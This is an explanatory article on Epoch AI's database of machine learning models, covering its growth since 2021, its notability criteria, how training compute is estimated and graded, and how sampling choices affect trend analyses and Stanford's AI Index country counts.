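# Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database: its history, criteria, estimates and use in forecasts

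## What the database records, and how it grew from a 2021 list

Epoch AI's Notable AI Models database is a public collection of facts and estimates about machine learning models, which are computer programs that learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks and forecasts AI development, maintains the collection and lets anyone reuse it under a licence that requires only credit. The entries go back to 1950, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put the total at more than 3,700 models. Since July 2025, Epoch has called the whole collection "Data on AI Models", and "Notable AI Models" is now the name of one part of it.

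The quantities that matter most in the database are parameter count, training compute and dataset size. Developers train a model by running it on examples and adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model's parameters; in a neural network they are the weights and biases. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed. A chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for 10,000 seconds performs 10^18 FLOP.) Dataset size is the number of distinct examples in the training data, and its unit depends on the task. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI's documentation from 2023 and early 2024, the unit is images for an image classifier, words for a language model and timesteps for a system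 that learns by trial and error.

Forecasters use these numbers as a proxy for progress, which is hard to measure directly, because models have tended to become more capable as developers trained them with more compute, parameters and data. They favour compute because it is the easiest of the three to quantify and because its growth has been remarkably regular over the decades, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

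### One entry: Llama 2-70B

Epoch explains its columns using Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023 and one of the best-documented recent models. The values in the table below come from the November 2026 version of *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields. The last column gives the share of all 3,731 models for which Epoch has filled in that field.

| Field | Llama 2-70B | Models with an entry |
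|---|---|---|
| Organization | Meta AI (industry, United States) | 98% |
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | nearly 100% |
| Domain | Language | 98% |
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 64% |
| Training compute | about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 38% |
| Training hardware | NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80 GB | 32% |
| Hardware quantity | 1,000 chips | 23% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
| Hardware utilization | 0.42 | 2% |
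| Training power draw | 795,557 watts | 21% |
| Training compute cost | $1,102,561 (2023 dollars) | 6% |
| Citations | 16,911 | 40% |
| Notability criteria | historical significance, significant use, highly cited, training cost | 30% |
| Confidence | Confident | 95% |
| Model accessibility | open weights, restricted use | 77% |

Epoch's staff use free-text notes beside the numbers to record where a value came from. The notes for Llama 2-70B contain two calculations of training compute. The first multiplies the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported for this model by the chip's top speed and an assumed 40% utilization, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The second uses the model's 70 billion parameters and one pass through 2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results differ by about 9%, and the figure in the compute column is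 roughly midway between them. Readers can also check the fields against one another, since 1,000 chips running for 1,728 hours make 1.73 million chip-hours, very close to the number Meta published.

Few entries are this complete. Of the 3,731 models, only 1,429 have a figure for training compute, 225 have a cost and 63 have a utilization rate. A plot of training compute over time therefore covers well under half of the collection, and leans toward models whose developers published enough for an estimate. The notability field is filled in for 30% of models, but a blank there generally means that Epoch has not marked the model as notable, rather than that the information is missing.

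### The list of 2021

The database began with parameter counts alone. In June 2021 Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published a dataset giving the date and number of trainable parameters for 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. They believed it was the largest public dataset of its kind. Epoch now keeps the accompanying post, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, on its site.

They said they started with parameters because earlier research had linked model size to performance, size was a rough measure of complexity, and the number was usually in the paper or easy to work out from it. They hoped to help researchers and forecasters see one way models had grown more complex, and to separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to bigger models. The work was slow and involved hundreds of technical papers. In a short notice of 1 July, *Parameter counts in Machine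 Learning*, Sevilla (2021) invited volunteers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in a spreadsheet.

The three authors were frank about how they had picked the systems. They called their standard of notability subjective, though citation counts, awards and historical standing informed it, and they listed their own biases:

- academic publications over commercial systems, about which less information was available
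- recent systems over old ones
- papers in English
- papers with a parameter count ready to hand, in particular those about very large models that developers had built to find out how large a model could be
- vision, language and games over speech recognition, recommender systems and self-driving cars
- systems that the authors personally found interesting or impressive

The preference for very large models is probably the most troublesome item on the list for estimating a growth rate. Most of these models are recent, so including many of them can make the trend look steeper than it was for the field as a whole.

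The authors drew only weak conclusions. They saw no jump in model size in 2011–2012, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off, but they did see one in language models between 2016 and 2018. They could not determine precisely how fast those models grew afterwards. Most of the post gives a doubling time (the time model size took to double) of four to eight months, but an estimate by eye elsewhere in it gives three to five. They also doubted that size was the best measure, because some designs have many parameters but use far less compute on each one. Training compute and dataset size were arguably better indicators. They planned to add both next, and offered a bounty of $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to a total of $600.

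### Compute arrives, and then Epoch

Estimates of training compute followed within eight months. In February 2022 Sevilla and colleagues released a dataset of 123 "milestone" systems with an estimate for each, and used it to divide the history of machine learning into three eras. By their own comparison, the dataset had three times as many models as any earlier collection. *AI and Compute*, the 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that had set the standard, used 15 models. Part of the increase came from data that the team used, with permission, from three other trackers, Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker.

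The collection had not shrunk, but the count of 123 is lower than the previous year's 139 because the paper included only systems with a compute estimate. Compute estimates are harder to produce than parameter counts. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, July 2022) used 238 notable models that had a parameter count. It explained that readers can usually derive the number of parameters from a description of the architecture, while compute estimates are more uncertain.

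Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the organisation's founding to April 2022, between the two papers. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to the public on 27 June. The founding team consisted of the six people who wrote the February paper and Edu Roldán, a software engineer. They wanted to find out when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as that of the industrial revolution. They planned to base quantitative forecasts on the dataset's trends in past models, and to use the forecasts to decide which trends deserved more study.

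Epoch's later accounts give different dates for the database's origin. In the FAQ of *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI traces the dataset to the 2022 compute paper. When it announced a large expansion in 2023, it said the database built on a dataset of models and parameters first introduced in 2021. The 2021 date is better for the collection as a whole, though 2022 fits the compute column. Epoch's summary of itself, online in September 2026, also dates the organisation's founding to 2021, the year of the original list, but the institute was founded in 2022.

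The 2023 expansion was the first large one carried out by a staff. Rahman and Sevilla (2023) reported in *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, published on 25 October, that the team had collected or edited data for over 400 systems. In six months they had added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates, more estimates than the 2022 paper contained. The database then held more than 700 notable models.

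### Names and hosts

The collection has had four names, and a reader who meets them in different bibliographies could easily take them for four datasets.

The oldest is "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning" (PCD). In their February 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues asked readers to cite the data under that title, with nine people as authors and 2021 as the year. The public Google Sheet has the same title, but its author is Epoch and its year is 2022.

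The next name was "Epoch Database", which did not fully replace PCD. The *Epoch Database Guide* used the new name in its heading, but in early 2024 the citation at its foot still used the old one. On 2 May 2024, the heading of Epoch AI's public page for the data was "Epoch AI Database".

The name "Notable AI Models" must be newer than that page. On 19 June 2024 Epoch opened a section of its site called "Data on AI". The launch announcement mentions a "collection of notable AI models", which is more a description than a title, and a separate set of large-scale models, those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a page published the same day and last revised on 22 October, clearly uses the phrase as a title. So the name came into use after 2 May 2024 and no later than 22 October, by far the most likely moment being the June launch. *Small is Sufficient*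 (2025), a paper from outside Epoch on AI's energy consumption, cites "Data on notable AI models" with an access date of 16 January 2025.

The current name, "Data on AI Models", dates from July 2025. On 22 July, Epoch extended its documentation from notable models to every model it had recorded, and "notable" became one subset among several. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the overview page of the documentation, lists the others as frontier models (the few with the most training compute at their release), large-scale models, and all models. The last group includes entries that Epoch's researchers found while studying other questions, such as algorithmic progress or AI for biology. Epoch had already been collecting this wider set of models, with little documentation. The old Google Sheet had one tab for all systems and another for notable ones, and the guide of 2023–24 offered both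 as downloads.

On 22 January 2024, Epoch replaced the Google Sheet with a view on its own website from Airtable, an online database service. It added the "Data on AI" section that June. Today most researchers will want the CSV files, which are plain-text tables that any statistics program can open. By September 2025 Epoch offered four, covering notable, large-scale, frontier and all models.

### What the sizes count

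The published sizes make sense only with a note of what each one counts.

| Date | Size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 139 | systems with a parameter count | Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón |
| February 2022 | 123 | systems with a training compute estimate | Sevilla and colleagues |
| July 2022 | 238 | notable models with a parameter count | Villalobos and colleagues |
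| October 2023 | over 700 | notable models | Epoch AI |
| June 2024 | over 800 | notable models | Epoch AI |
| November 2026 | 1,128 | models with at least one notability criterion | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | 3,545 | all models | Epoch AI's *Inclusion* |
| November 2026 | 3,731 | all models | Epoch AI |

The number of notable models in the database grew by about 60%, from 700 in 2023 to 1,128 in 2026. The 2026 total of 3,731 is not comparable with the 2023 figure because it includes 2,603 models that are not marked as notable. Epoch admits any model that has reliable documentation, includes a learning component and has been trained, and decides separately whether to mark it as notable. The database covers the period since 1950, but in June 2026 only 215 entries dated from before 2010, mostly famous systems mentioned in textbooks and reviews.

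Epoch's round numbers are an unreliable guide to the database's current size. In June 2026, the overview page still said "over two thousand" when the exact count was 3,545. In September, Epoch's summary of its datasets said "3,200+", although the database's main page had given over 3,500 in July. It is better to cite the exact counts in the documentation, with their dates.

### Two changelogs

Epoch has published two histories of changes, which do not overlap. The older one is at the end of the *Epoch Database Guide* and has eight entries, from 20 July 2023 to 26 February 2024. The entries record changes including a new status of "Wrong" for records with known mistakes, rules for standardising organisation names, new columns for fine-tuning compute (the compute used to train an existing model further) and for foundation models, and the end of the Google Sheet. Epoch also renamed the "Epistemic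 status" column to "Confidence" and the "Inclusion criteria" column to "Notability criteria", which can break scripts that look for the old headings.

Epoch AI's current *Changelog* had three entries in May 2026. The first, dated 19 June 2024, covers the launch of "Data on AI" and a new definition of the Confidence field. The second, dated 2 May 2025, covers a new column order, a clarification of the frontier label and a revised power draw formula that allows for models older than modern data centres. The third, dated 22 July 2025, covers the wider documentation.

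Nearly all the entries in the two changelogs concern columns, definitions and page layout. Neither changelog lists any model that Epoch added, removed or corrected, or shows an old value beside a new one. Both also omit some changes of definition. The 2023–24 guide gave training costs in 2020 dollars and preferred the developers' own figure where there was one, while the fields page of November 2026 uses 2023 dollars and Epoch's own method of estimation. Another unrecorded change came between February and October 2024, when high training cost became a ground for notability.

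According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add models almost every day, including older models newly identified as notable. They often add a compute estimate some time after the rest of an entry. A script refreshes citation counts each month, and the CSV files are updated daily to match the database. A chart of the years 2010 to 2022 drawn from today's file will therefore include models that were not in the database in 2022, and may show different values for some that were.

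This makes old results harder to reproduce. An access date in a bibliography shows when someone consulted the file, but the file at that address has since changed. The old guide mentions a monthly backup, which went to Epoch's own Google Drive. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by saving the CSV on the day of the analysis, noting which of the four files it is and any filters applied, and publishing the copy with the results, as the licence allows. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), a study that draws on Epoch's notable models, did something similar by depositing its code and the information behind its experiments on Zenodo, a public research archive.

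## Which models count as notable

A documented, trained model can enter the database, but it counts as notable only if it was also important in some way. Epoch has changed its definition of importance several times since 2021.

| Date | What made a model notable | Citations needed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The authors' own judgement, informed by citations, awards and whether later work treated the paper as seminal | over 1,000 |
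| February 2022 | A learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art, plus at least one of: citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, use in a notable setting. For models from 2020 onward, a subjective choice | over 1,000 |
| 2023–24 | Any one of: a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark, citations, historical relevance, significant use | over 1,000 |
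| June 2026 | Any one of: citations; a training cost above $1 million (in 2023 dollars) or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater; over one million monthly users; state-of-the-art performance; historical significance; equal notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff | over 5,000 |

The 2021 rule is from the original post on Epoch AI's site, and Sevilla and colleagues gave the 2022 version in an appendix. The later rules are from Epoch AI's 2023–24 guide and its June 2026 inclusion page.

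In 2022, advancing the state of the art was a general requirement. It is now one of several ways to qualify. Another is historical significance, which is included partly because many early neural networks performed worse than other methods but strongly influenced later work. Staff can also include models that the other criteria miss, such as one that is unusually cheap for its performance on an important task but is not the best at it.

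It is unclear exactly when the citation threshold rose to 5,000, because Epoch AI's changelog has no entry for the change. It came between February 2024, when the old guide was last edited, and December 2025, when *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on comparing AI systems across different tests, listed both the new threshold and the 1% rule. The main data page still gave 1,000 in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, which had not corrected it by 23 November. Anyone who gives 1,000 as the current figure has probably taken it from that page.

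### The state-of-the-art test

Citations and users are fairly easy to count. Deciding whether a model was state of the art takes more judgement. Epoch AI requires good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at the time for "a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a top result on a recognised benchmark, which is a standard test that lets researchers compare models. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it meets any one of these conditions:

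- it has at least 100 citations
- at least three research groups have made ten or more submissions to it in total
- a reputable peer-reviewed venue has published a paper in which the benchmark is a key result

Even a small team could meet this criterion with a good result on a specialised benchmark. Where no benchmark result exists, Epoch also accepts other evidence, such as a high-quality study of user preferences. GraphCast, a weather prediction model, qualified through a comparison with other models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark.

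Epoch's documentation includes four example cases. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on a system that learned to play Atari video games, qualifies easily because it describes a trained model, has over 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art in autonomous game playing. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator (SNARC) has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch includes it for its historical significance as one of the first neural learning systems.

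The other two cases do not qualify. *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem* is a historically significant thesis, but it cannot enter the database because it is entirely theoretical and has no trained model. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* has trained models but meets none of the notability criteria. The models are small, the paper is not highly cited, and its purpose was to study how performance changes with scale rather than to set a record.

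Epoch's table marks both "No", but under the current rules the board games paper could enter the database without the notable label. The table probably dates from before July 2025. Until then, the documentation covered only notable models.

### Frontier and large-scale models

The frontier and large-scale labels depend only on training compute. The frontier threshold rises as developers train larger models, while the large-scale threshold stays at 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the large-scale threshold.

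Epoch AI narrowed its definition of a frontier model between July and November 2026. In its June documentation overview and on its main data page in July, it defined frontier models as the top 10 by training compute at release. By late November, it had changed this to the top 5 on the main page and in its guide to the fields, where it counted 138 frontier models. A study that uses "Epoch's frontier models" should therefore state the cutoff and the date.

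Many large-scale models are not notable. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. By November 2026 it had flagged 521 models as definitely or possibly above the threshold. A count of notable models above some level of compute therefore omits many other models above that level. Epoch warned that for thresholds far below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which covered only notable ones.

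The omission of many models from the notable set also affected *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast from outside Epoch. The paper projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. It treated its median projections as leaning towards a lower bound because of the missing models.

### How the criteria shape the sample

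The criteria also affect which kinds of models appear in a chart of notable models. Epoch acknowledges several biases in its data, but the effects of the citation and cost rules described here are inferences from the rules, not Epoch's findings.

A model released last year will rarely have 5,000 citations, so most recent models have to qualify through cost, users, performance or staff discretion. Few university groups can spend $1 million on a training run or attract a million monthly users. An academic model from 2025 can still qualify on performance, but if its importance only becomes clear later, it won't be listed as notable until then. Raising the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 makes that wait longer. Industry's dominance in recent years may therefore be partly due to these criteria, although companies do train most of the largest models.

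The cost rule has a more direct effect on compute trends. Most of the cost of training is computation, so choosing models by cost is close to choosing them by compute, which is what the trend is supposed to measure. The 1% rule also raises the minimum above $1 million once the most expensive model so far costs more than $100 million. If that model cost $300 million, the minimum would be $3 million.

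In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that spending on large models was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If the most expensive model cost $300 million at the start, its successor would cost $720 million after one year and about $1.7 billion after two. The minimum needed to qualify on cost would rise from $3 million to $7.2 million and then to about $17 million. A $5 million model would qualify on cost at the start but not a year later. The cheapest models that qualify only on cost would therefore become more expensive at the same rate as the most expensive models, regardless of what happened to the cost of ordinary models.

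Epoch doesn't specify whether "to date" means up to the model's release or up to today. Its example entry, Llama 2-70B, suggests the former. Epoch estimates that the model cost about $1.1 million to train, and the entry still had the training cost label in November 2026, when 1% of the most expensive model's cost must have been well above that. However, Epoch may not have reviewed the entry.

When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. This keeps one family from dominating the statistics, but it leaves the smaller versions that many people use underrepresented.

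These preferences could make growth look too fast or too slow. The 2021 list's preference for very large recent models could make it look too fast, but Sevilla and colleagues thought that including more of these models in their 2022 results had made growth look too slow by lengthening the estimated doubling times. In their data, the compute of the largest models had doubled about every 10 months since late 2015, compared with about every 6 months for the rest, so giving the largest models more weight would lower the average growth rate. Both arguments are sound, and which effect is stronger depends on the period. Over several decades, the large recent models make the trend steeper, but within the last few years of that dataset they flattened it.

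The same paper considers the effect of adding many less-cited papers. Additions spread evenly over time would lower the whole trend line, because such papers usually report smaller experiments, but would not change its slope. The paper describes an even spread as unlikely, since obscure papers from decades ago are much harder to find than recent ones.

The database's coverage is uneven, and Epoch considers it most thorough for language and vision models from 2018 onward. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from that period, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010 to 2018. Epoch has not searched the years before 2010 systematically, and the 2022 paper's growth rate for 1952 to 2010 was based on only 19 models. Coverage of specialised fields such as audio generation is probably less complete.

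Epoch has been fairly open about these limits, and in 2022 Sevilla and colleagues told readers to "beware of jumping to strong conclusions". Researchers who need a different sample can apply their own rule to the wider collection, though this cannot recover models that Epoch never recorded. For *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, a study of how scientists use AI, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built on Epoch's data and kept the 1,629 of 2,100 candidates that met their definition of a foundation model, a pretrained model that people can adapt to many tasks. They still expected some models to be missing because the field moves so quickly.

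### The AI Index and its country counts

The best-known use of the notable label is probably in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report uses Epoch's data to count the notable models that each country produces. A country gets credit for a model if at least one author works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts once for each.

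Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) listed 40 notable models from the United States for 2024, 15 from China and 3 from France. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) listed 50 from the United States for 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The Next Web (2026) compared the two editions and reported that China's count had doubled from 15 while America's had grown more modestly.

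But the 2026 edition also states that the number of new models fell in all major geographic areas. The two statements conflict because the editions use different snapshots of the database, and Epoch added many 2024 models between the snapshots. Stanford warns in both editions that yearly totals may not match those it published before. Its charts of how developers released their models show how large the revisions were.

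| Year of release | Notable models, snapshot of 17 March 2025 | Notable models, snapshot of 12 February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |
| 2025 | not covered | 95 | |

The total for 2024 rose by 61%. If the 2026 edition is right that both countries produced fewer models in 2025 than in 2024, its revised 2024 counts must be at least 51 for the United States and 31 for China. On that basis, China's count fell slightly in 2025 rather than doubling, because the revised 2024 figure was at least twice the one Stanford first published.

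The revisions also weaken the 2025 edition's finding that the number of notable models fell sharply, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. That edition suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be among the causes. In the later snapshot, the number falls from 119 to 98, a drop of 18% instead of 42%. Much of the original decline came from delays in recording models. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The 2025 total of 95 comes from a snapshot taken only six weeks after the year ended, so it will probably rise too, and the small fall from 98 may disappear.

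Late additions can only raise a count, so they cannot explain the lower totals for 2016 to 2020. Raising the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 would lower those totals, since models of that age have had time to pass 1,000 citations but many would still be short of 5,000. If that is the reason, Epoch probably changed the threshold between March and December 2025, though corrections to individual entries could also have lowered the counts.

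Stanford cautions that the data are not a census and that Epoch may overlook models from countries that receive less coverage. The cost criterion may also favour countries where developers have the most money. The Next Web reported private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. An expensive American model can qualify on cost alone, while a strong Chinese model trained cheaply has to qualify through performance, users or staff discretion. Comparisons between years are safer when all the data come from a single snapshot and the latest year is treated as incomplete.

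## How the numbers are estimated, graded and corrected

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch enters that figure. Most developers don't, so most of the compute values in the database are Epoch's own estimates. The *Estimation* section of Epoch's documentation describes three methods. Staff can count the operations that training required, calculate how much arithmetic the hardware did, or infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. They prefer to count operations when they have enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. They fall back on benchmark scores for models whose developers disclose very little.

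### Counting operations

When a neural network processes an example, each connection takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is therefore three times the forward pass, repeated for every example and every epoch (one pass through the training data):

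training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × epochs

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token, so the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

For Llama 2-70B, this is 6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the higher of the two results in the model's notes. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, Epoch counts only the active parameters.

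The short formula can be noticeably off for small models. Epoch's worked example is the transformer from *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for a forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, so the total is about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula, with Epoch's count of 210 million parameters, would give about 9.5 × 10^18, or 36% more. Most of the difference comes from the embeddings, tables that convert words into numbers. They contain about 62 million parameters, but looking up a value in a table takes no multiplication.

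### Counting chip time

The hardware method starts from the chips and how long they ran:

training compute = chips × training time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's top speed according to its manufacturer. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieved, typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The lower result for Llama 2-70B comes from Meta's chip-hours and the A100 chip's peak of about 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

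1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The entry for Llama 2-70B also lists a utilization of 0.4191975. Epoch seems to have calculated this number from its compute estimate, because it is exactly the 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in the compute column divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at full speed. The utilization therefore can't serve as an independent check on the compute estimate.

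ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, needs more guesswork. OpenAI's blog post gave about 2,500 V100-days for the largest version but not the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used for each number. Epoch assumes a 16-bit format, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 0.3:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

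A utilization of 0.5 would raise this to 1.35 × 10^22. An unknown number format can change an estimate more. MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix hardware. Epoch estimates that these unknowns could change the figure by a factor of four.

Epoch counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, which matches how manufacturers usually report chip speeds, though some sources count it as one. It does not adjust for number format, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

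### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. If a developer discloses neither the size of a model nor its hardware, Epoch can use this relationship in reverse:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the models in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to the models with known values.
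3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median across the benchmarks.

Newer models need less training compute to reach the same score because algorithms improve, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. To estimate compute for the leading language models of 2024, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do extra computation when they answer a question, which may change how their scores relate to training compute.

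To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated them from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the results were:

| Model held out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
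| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

The test could only cover models whose developers had disclosed enough to check the estimates, and the method may work less well on the models it is meant for, whose developers disclose less. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, the estimates from benchmark scores and from hardware disagree. The benchmark scores gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the low ends of both ranges with 30% utilization give about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high ends with 50% give about 7 × 10^26. Even the low result is over 40% above the benchmark estimate.

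Epoch warns researchers not to use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study how benchmark scores depend on compute. These estimates already assume such a relationship, so the study would partly measure Epoch's own curves. A column for the estimation method lets users filter these entries out.

### What the compute and dataset figures cover

The compute column covers the training of the model and of any pretrained model the developer built on. It excludes experiments before the final run and any attempts the developer abandoned.

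These can use far more compute than the final run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports of figures shown to investors. The final run of GPT-4.5 would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, based on Epoch's ranges for chips, days and hourly price. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development probably used more in total.

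Estimates that count operations can also miss part of the final training run if the only known dataset is the one for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage. This omission used to matter little because pretraining took about 100 times as much compute as the later stages (post-training) for most language models. It began to matter more in September 2024, when developers of reasoning models started to expand post-training quickly.

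Dataset size doesn't count repetition, so a model trained ten times on the same million images has a dataset size of one million. The 2023–24 guide measured language datasets in words, and Epoch's notes typically convert at 0.75 words per token. But *Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 snapshot of part of the database with notes on each entry, mixes words and tokens in the same column. It lists 6.75 trillion (words) for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B and 15.6 trillion (tokens) for Llama 3.1-405B. The Llama figure is 2.3 times as large, but when both datasets are measured in tokens, Llama's is only 1.7 times as large. Comparing dataset sizes therefore requires reading the notes.

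### The confidence labels

Every reviewed estimate gets one of three grades. Epoch AI defined these grades in words in its guide until June 2024, when it redefined them as 90% ranges. The true value should fall within a grade's range nine times out of ten.

| Label | Definition until June 2024 | 90% range since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Sources reported all the inputs, and Epoch made no significant assumptions | within 3 times, either way |
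| Likely | Epoch assumed some inputs, but had most of the key information and could easily compare similar systems | within 10 times, either way |
| Speculative | Epoch made several assumptions that could be wrong | within 31 times, either way |

For a Likely entry of 10^24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25. The top of a Speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom.

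Under the new definitions, an estimate's label depends on the size of its possible error rather than the number of assumptions behind it. An estimate that assumes a utilization rate can still be Confident, because the result changes little across the usual range of 0.3 to 0.5. The MedBERT entry is labeled Likely because of its fourfold uncertainty. Each entry has one label for its compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the most uncertain of the three. A model with an exact, published parameter count can therefore be labeled Speculative because its compute is uncertain.

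GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a Speculative entry. OpenAI never disclosed the training details, so Epoch estimated the hardware and duration from second-hand reports and arrived at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The notes on the entry give a 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, which is narrower than the range for a Confident entry. The Speculative label implies a much wider range, roughly 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The range in the notes probably assumes that the reports are broadly correct, while the label allows for the possibility that they aren't. For a single important model, the notes are much more informative than the label.

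Epoch's grades are not always consistent. The 2025 snapshot marks Doubao-pro, a ByteDance language model, as Speculative. Its parameter count comes from a post on a Chinese investment site, and Epoch inferred the dataset's size from a rough storage figure. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which has its own grades, gives the same compute value but labels it "High-precision", even though the inputs are imprecise.

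Some estimates also depend on others. Inflection AI reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. For Grok-2, Epoch relied on comparisons with GPT-4 and Grok-3 by its developer, xAI, yet the snapshot labels Grok-2 Confident. An error in the GPT-4 estimate could therefore affect the estimates for other models.

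### Finding and fixing mistakes

The post on the 2021 list, which Epoch AI now hosts, described it as "quite likely" that the list contained some mistakes. It offered a $5 bounty for each correction or addition, up to a maximum of 120. In the Google Sheet that followed, Epoch AI asked readers to comment if they noticed incorrect or missing data.

By 2023 Epoch had a formal review process, which it described in the old guide. Outsiders could submit models through a form, and the database manager reviewed each entry before adding it. Reviewers checked that the required fields were complete and that the values looked reasonable, including whether the model was much larger than its peers or used much more compute than others from the same year. They checked Confident entries more closely and looked thoroughly at a sample of any new contributor's work, but they did not have to redo every calculation.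 The database manager also arranged periodic spot checks of existing entries.

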